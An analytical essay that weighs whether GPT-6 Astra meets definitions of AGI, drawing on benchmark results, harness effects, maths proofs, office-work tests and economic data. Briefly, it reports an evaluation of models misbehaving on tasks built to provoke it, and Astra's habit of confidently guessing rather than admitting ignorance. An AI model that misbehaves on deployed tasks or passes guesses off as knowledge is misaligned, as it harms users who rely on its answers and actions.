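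The score depends on how many actions the model needs. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the formula for a level was

score = (actions in the human baseline / actions the model took)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% and a model that takes 100 gets 1%. The baseline was the second-best first attempt among testers who had signed up to solve puzzles. Critics objected that this baseline made models look worse than they would if compared with an average person. ARC Prize uses the median tester for comparison in its analysis of Astra.

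Even so, every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one common failure, a model understood an action's immediate effect but fit it into a false theory of the whole game.

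ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare developers on equal terms, lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, a "provider adapter", preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The table shows Astra's score and the approximate cost of the whole test at four reasoning levels.

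| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

The test cost less to run when Astra reasoned more, because it finished games in fewer actions. Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this effectively human parity on the benchmark in a statement OpenAI published at the launch.

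In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% with the adapter, but it scored only 70.3% with the standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a larger gap than Astra, scoring 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% with the standard harness.

### Memory between moves

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the difference to software. Astra clearly needed the harness to reach 99.9%, but the harness alone wasn't enough. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same kind of harness tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness. Yet it still scored far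 below Astra, which also beats it easily on the official harness.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings that every customer can use. By that standard, the higher score is a reasonable measure of the product customers get. The lower score is better for comparing models from different developers.

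The gap suggests that Astra could usually work out a game's rules but had trouble remembering them. With the standard harness, Astra keeps only what it writes down from one request to the next. In that setup, raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased the score by 24 points. With the adapter, the same change made almost no difference. Perhaps much of the extra effort with the standard harness went into reconstructing earlier thoughts.

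Claude's score of 81.2% shows that good notes can replace much of the lost reasoning. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on a much smaller open model that runs on a single graphics card. The agents test guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, then record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. They scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without any change to the model's weights during the test games. Faisal describes another approach, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, that won the competition's prize for papers. It gives the model a complete record of what it has seen and done, and lets it search that record with code.

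All these methods preserve information within one game. None of them tests the kind of memory an employee builds up over a year, and Astra's weights don't change when it wins or loses. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore strong evidence that a network can learn a small, unfamiliar system quickly, but weak evidence about whether it can learn a job.

ARC Prize has warned against reading such a score as proof of AGI. It plans to launch a successor benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

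### Mathematics and physics

Astra's best results outside games are in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems written by mathematicians, with answers a computer can check. Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version, against 83.0% for Sol. OpenAI gives no human score, but the problems span so many specialities that no single mathematician could be expected to solve most of them. In a 2025 contest on easier FrontierMath problems, teams given four and a half hours solved about 19% on average.

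Open problems are better evidence than tests because their answers could not have been in the training data. In 2013 and 2014, mathematicians showed that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that number to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years.

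Other systems went further. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. An internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, for the case where an outside force acts on the fluid. Astra turned that proof into a form that a computer can verify. AGI Society sensibly points out that the abilities of several AI systems don't all belong to Astra, but a result from any of them counts as evidence of what networks of simple units can do.

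Results in physics are similar. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, which would typically take a leading expert up to a day each. Astra got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of less than $3 per calculation. In several cases where it had seemed wrong, the mistake was in the human solution.

Unlike most jobs, these tasks come with an exact statement of what would count as an answer. The tests leave out other parts of work, such as choosing the question, persuading colleagues that it matters and noticing that the client wanted something else.

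### Work on a computer

On tests that imitate office work, Astra does well but fails often.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (offline tasks) | Use ordinary desktop programs to complete long tasks | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete professional work with many steps | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Run business processes across several applications | 18.1% | 41.4% |

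The OSWorld figure includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so the share that Astra finishes completely may be much lower. Astra took about 40 minutes per task on average, compared with 75 for Sol. People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original 2024 OSWorld, but those tasks were much shorter, so Astra's similar score doesn't mean that it has reached human level. OpenAI's results include no human scores for any of the three tests.

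A 41% success rate is far less useful than it sounds if nobody knows in advance which 41% will succeed, because someone then has to check every result. But Astra's largest improvement was also on AutomationBench, where it more than doubled Sol's score in one release. GPT-6.2 Astra added another 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

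Praise for an AI model's legal work can easily obscure how far the model is from human-level usefulness. In September, Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, said that Astra approached legal work as a discerning lawyer does. In November he reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had completed more than three times as many tasks on Harvey's benchmark as the September model, which must therefore have completed fewer than a third of them.

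The newer model isn't better at everything. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra in programming agents. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), relaying another outlet, reports user complaints that the model stopped to ask odd questions, gave answers that were hard to interpret, or repeated the same steps in a loop, particularly on long tasks. Online complaints don't reliably show how common these faults are, but a short test could easily miss them.

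How much supervision a system needs also depends on what it does when things go wrong. OpenAI tested its models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. Sol produced a bad outcome in 22.0% of them and Astra in 2.4%. This makes it easier to leave Astra unsupervised with a customer database, but its failure rate would still worry a bank, even though the tasks were deliberately difficult.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

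A good colleague admits when they don't know something. AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions across many subjects and measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, but at maximum effort Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses at the same rate as Astra. It would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and decline the remaining 16. About 24 of its 84 answers would therefore be wrong, and they may be worded just as confidently as the rest. A lawyer or doctor who relied on it would have to check every answer that mattered.

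Frequent guessing doesn't seem to come from using simple units. Gemini 4 Argon, also a network of artificial neurons, guessed only 4% of the time in the same firm's October tests. Training probably explains much of the difference, because training that doesn't penalize guessing gives a model no incentive to abstain. But a low guessing rate isn't enough to make a model useful, since a model that never answered anything would score 0%.

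### Work that a client would accept

Paid work is a stricter standard than a benchmark score. In October 2025, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money. The projects included animation, architecture, video editing and data analysis, and took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

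In GDPval, OpenAI's own measure of economic work, models produce documents, spreadsheets and other products from 44 occupations. Professionals compare each model's version with one by an experienced person, without knowing which is which. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of those comparisons.

Both results can be right because the tasks differed. GDPval tasks come with the relevant files and a clear request, and usually require only one or a few files in response. The freelance projects were longer, used more kinds of media and could fail because of one corrupted file or missing scene. Many jobs include both kinds of task, so a model can write a better report than a professional and still be unable to run the project the report is part of.

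Both results also predate GPT-6, and OpenAI reported no GDPval score for Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* gives the missing score as one reason to doubt how much Astra proves. At the launch, OpenAI showed Astra formatting a contract, laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) noted that its reliability on such work in the real world remained to be seen.

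### Effects in firms

AI's economic effects have been modest so far. If it could already do most jobs as well as people, larger effects should eventually appear in company accounts. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, near the bottom of its range for the previous two years.

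These figures are weak evidence about GPT-6. McKinsey's survey came before Astra, and the productivity figure covers only its first four weeks. Firms also need time to reorganise around a new tool. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors saw large gains only decades later, after owners had redesigned the buildings. National productivity also depends on interest rates, investment and many other factors.

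Still, an employee who was as capable as a skilled person and cost a few dollars an hour would be valuable without any redesign, because a manager could hand over the work without supervising it. The slow effects suggest that the models of early 2026 weren't equivalent to such an employee, even if they were very good tools.

### Hands and wheels

OpenAI's definition of AGI includes physical work, but there is less evidence that GPT-6-class systems can do it. Artificial Analysis has begun to test how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. The firm calls the test a research preview and is adding harder tasks, because the best models can already do most of the basic ones. So language models can direct a robot through simple jobs, but these are much easier than plumbing or nursing. Making an omelette in an unfamiliar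 kitchen, which Zador and colleagues use as an example, is a fair example of what remains to be achieved.

Driving is the physical skill in which AI has the longest public record. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars give more than half a million driverless rides a week. Waymo calculated that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million miles than comparable human drivers would have been.

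In the same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Even a human driver who crashes more often would nearly always know to stay behind the patrol cars. Waymo's system is also specialised. It uses detailed maps and several kinds of sensor, operates only in certain areas and can ask remote staff for advice. The system is good evidence that trained networks can do valuable physical work safely, but a person who learns to drive can also do other physical work, such as unloading a van.

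### Has AGI arrived?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing for Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). In an interview quoted by AGI Society, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the same claim, and both men help to lead companies that profit from the belief that AGI has arrived. Neither man named a test, so the claim has to be checked against definitions that other people can apply.

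**OpenAI's charter** bases its standard on economically valuable work, and Astra doesn't meet that standard on the published evidence. Astra fails more than half of the tasks in AutomationBench and can't do most physical jobs, and OpenAI hasn't reported a score for it on the company's own test of economic work.

ARC Prize's definition requires a system to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. With the adapter, Astra matched human efficiency on one family of games, but the definition also covers languages, crafts and jobs that take months to learn. The efficiency comparison also leaves out the network's earlier training on thousands of times more text than any person has read.

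Hendrycks and colleagues' profile of ten abilities excludes physical skills, which helps Astra, and Astra would surely get full marks for mathematics. But neither its fixed weights nor its searchable notes give it the kind of long-term memory on which GPT-5 scored zero. The profile also counts making things up as a failure to retrieve what one knows, so frequent guessing would lower its score.

Chen and colleagues already counted earlier models as generally intelligent, so on their view Astra only strengthens the case.

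AGI Society found no generally accepted test, so it compared Astra against a wider range of proposals, going back to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. For that test, its table cites earlier GPT models instead of Astra. Other proposals require a body, such as Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a system has to do the jobs that people are paid for, comes closest to measuring general usefulness. AGI Society concludes that Astra's results cover several proposed components of general intelligence, but that nobody has tested it directly on others.

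### The ten tasks

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance, but not AGI. He expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks and to perform best where a computer can verify the answer. The results above fit that prediction fairly well. He also pointed out that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had received early access.

As an alternative test, he offered ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had bet on at the end of 2024. Success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. In brief, an AI would have to:

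1. follow a new film and explain its plot and characters without inventing anything
2. do the same with a new novel
3. write lively short biographies without obvious false statements
4. learn almost any new video game within hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
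9. make Nobel-class scientific discoveries
10. turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

In September, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of these tasks. That claim is already harder to defend. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is an example of the tenth task, although one success is not enough to show that a system can handle "arbitrary" proofs. The solution itself may qualify for the ninth. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the fourth, but its games are small, while most commercial games have sound, fast action and hours of story.

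The list is an oddly balanced test of usefulness. Hardly anyone can win an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, but people who can't are still useful. A system could also pass eight of these tasks and be unable to remember a customer or carry a box. The items about films, biographies and legal briefs are better tests, because they require the reliability that ordinary work depends on.

### Symbols in a trained network

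Marcus had a second reason to welcome Astra. For years he had argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he found it extraordinarily vindicating that Astra writes them. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. In one game it recorded the level, the direction a central hub pointed and the lengths of the moving parts, then listed which control performed which operation.

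He has a point. Without such models, networks might have had to react to each picture of the grid as it came. In the earlier failures, systems identified local effects correctly but fitted them into a false theory, which looks like the lack of a good model. Astra's score drops when the harness discards its reasoning, which also suggests that the shorthand helps, though the discarded reasoning contains other things too.

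But a trained network, not a programmer, wrote the rules and the shorthand, one token at a time, much as a person who has never studied logic can make a table to solve a puzzle. This supports the claim that symbols are useful for reasoning, but counts against the stronger claim that engineers must build symbolic machinery into the system because networks can't acquire it. Marcus says the key question is how robust this ability is, and we can't settle that with ARC-AGI-3 because its games are all of roughly one kind.

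For comparison, Case and Danger describe a system that uses symbols and no neurons, AlexNot, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It tries to solve the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 by searching for short programs that explain the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, more than either scored alone.

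So built-in symbols can help, and they take very little compute. Other entries scored much higher with learned symbols. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, and Frieder's system scored 87.22%. Frieder's agents also solve the puzzles by writing and testing programs, but a language model writes the programs. The winning entry scored 91.25% on the private puzzles. Explicit programs seem to be a good way to express a solution, and trained networks are now much better than hand-built search at finding them.

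### Where the network ends

Each of these systems combines a network with other software. Astra's 99.9% score depended on software that preserved its reasoning, and its office work depends on a browser and spreadsheets. The strongest mathematical results use proof checkers. Frieder attributes the high scores to many complementary choices in design, training and use, none decisive on its own. The evidence therefore doesn't show that simplified neurons alone are enough for general usefulness.

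The harnesses, files and proof checkers that these networks rely on are ordinary software, and none of them models any part of the brain. People also depend on notebooks, calculators and colleagues, and few could do their jobs without them. If a network can do the work with such tools, the work doesn't require modelling the brain.

The harness is more of a problem if people have to redesign it for every new kind of work, because some of the general intelligence would then belong to the engineers. Chollet's rule about general-purpose settings guards against this on a benchmark, and the same settings helped both Sol and Astra in many games neither had seen. Office work is a harder test because each firm has its own software, rules and habits. A harness that keeps useful notes at one company may save the wrong things at another, whereas a new employee would usually work out what to note without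 an engineer's help.
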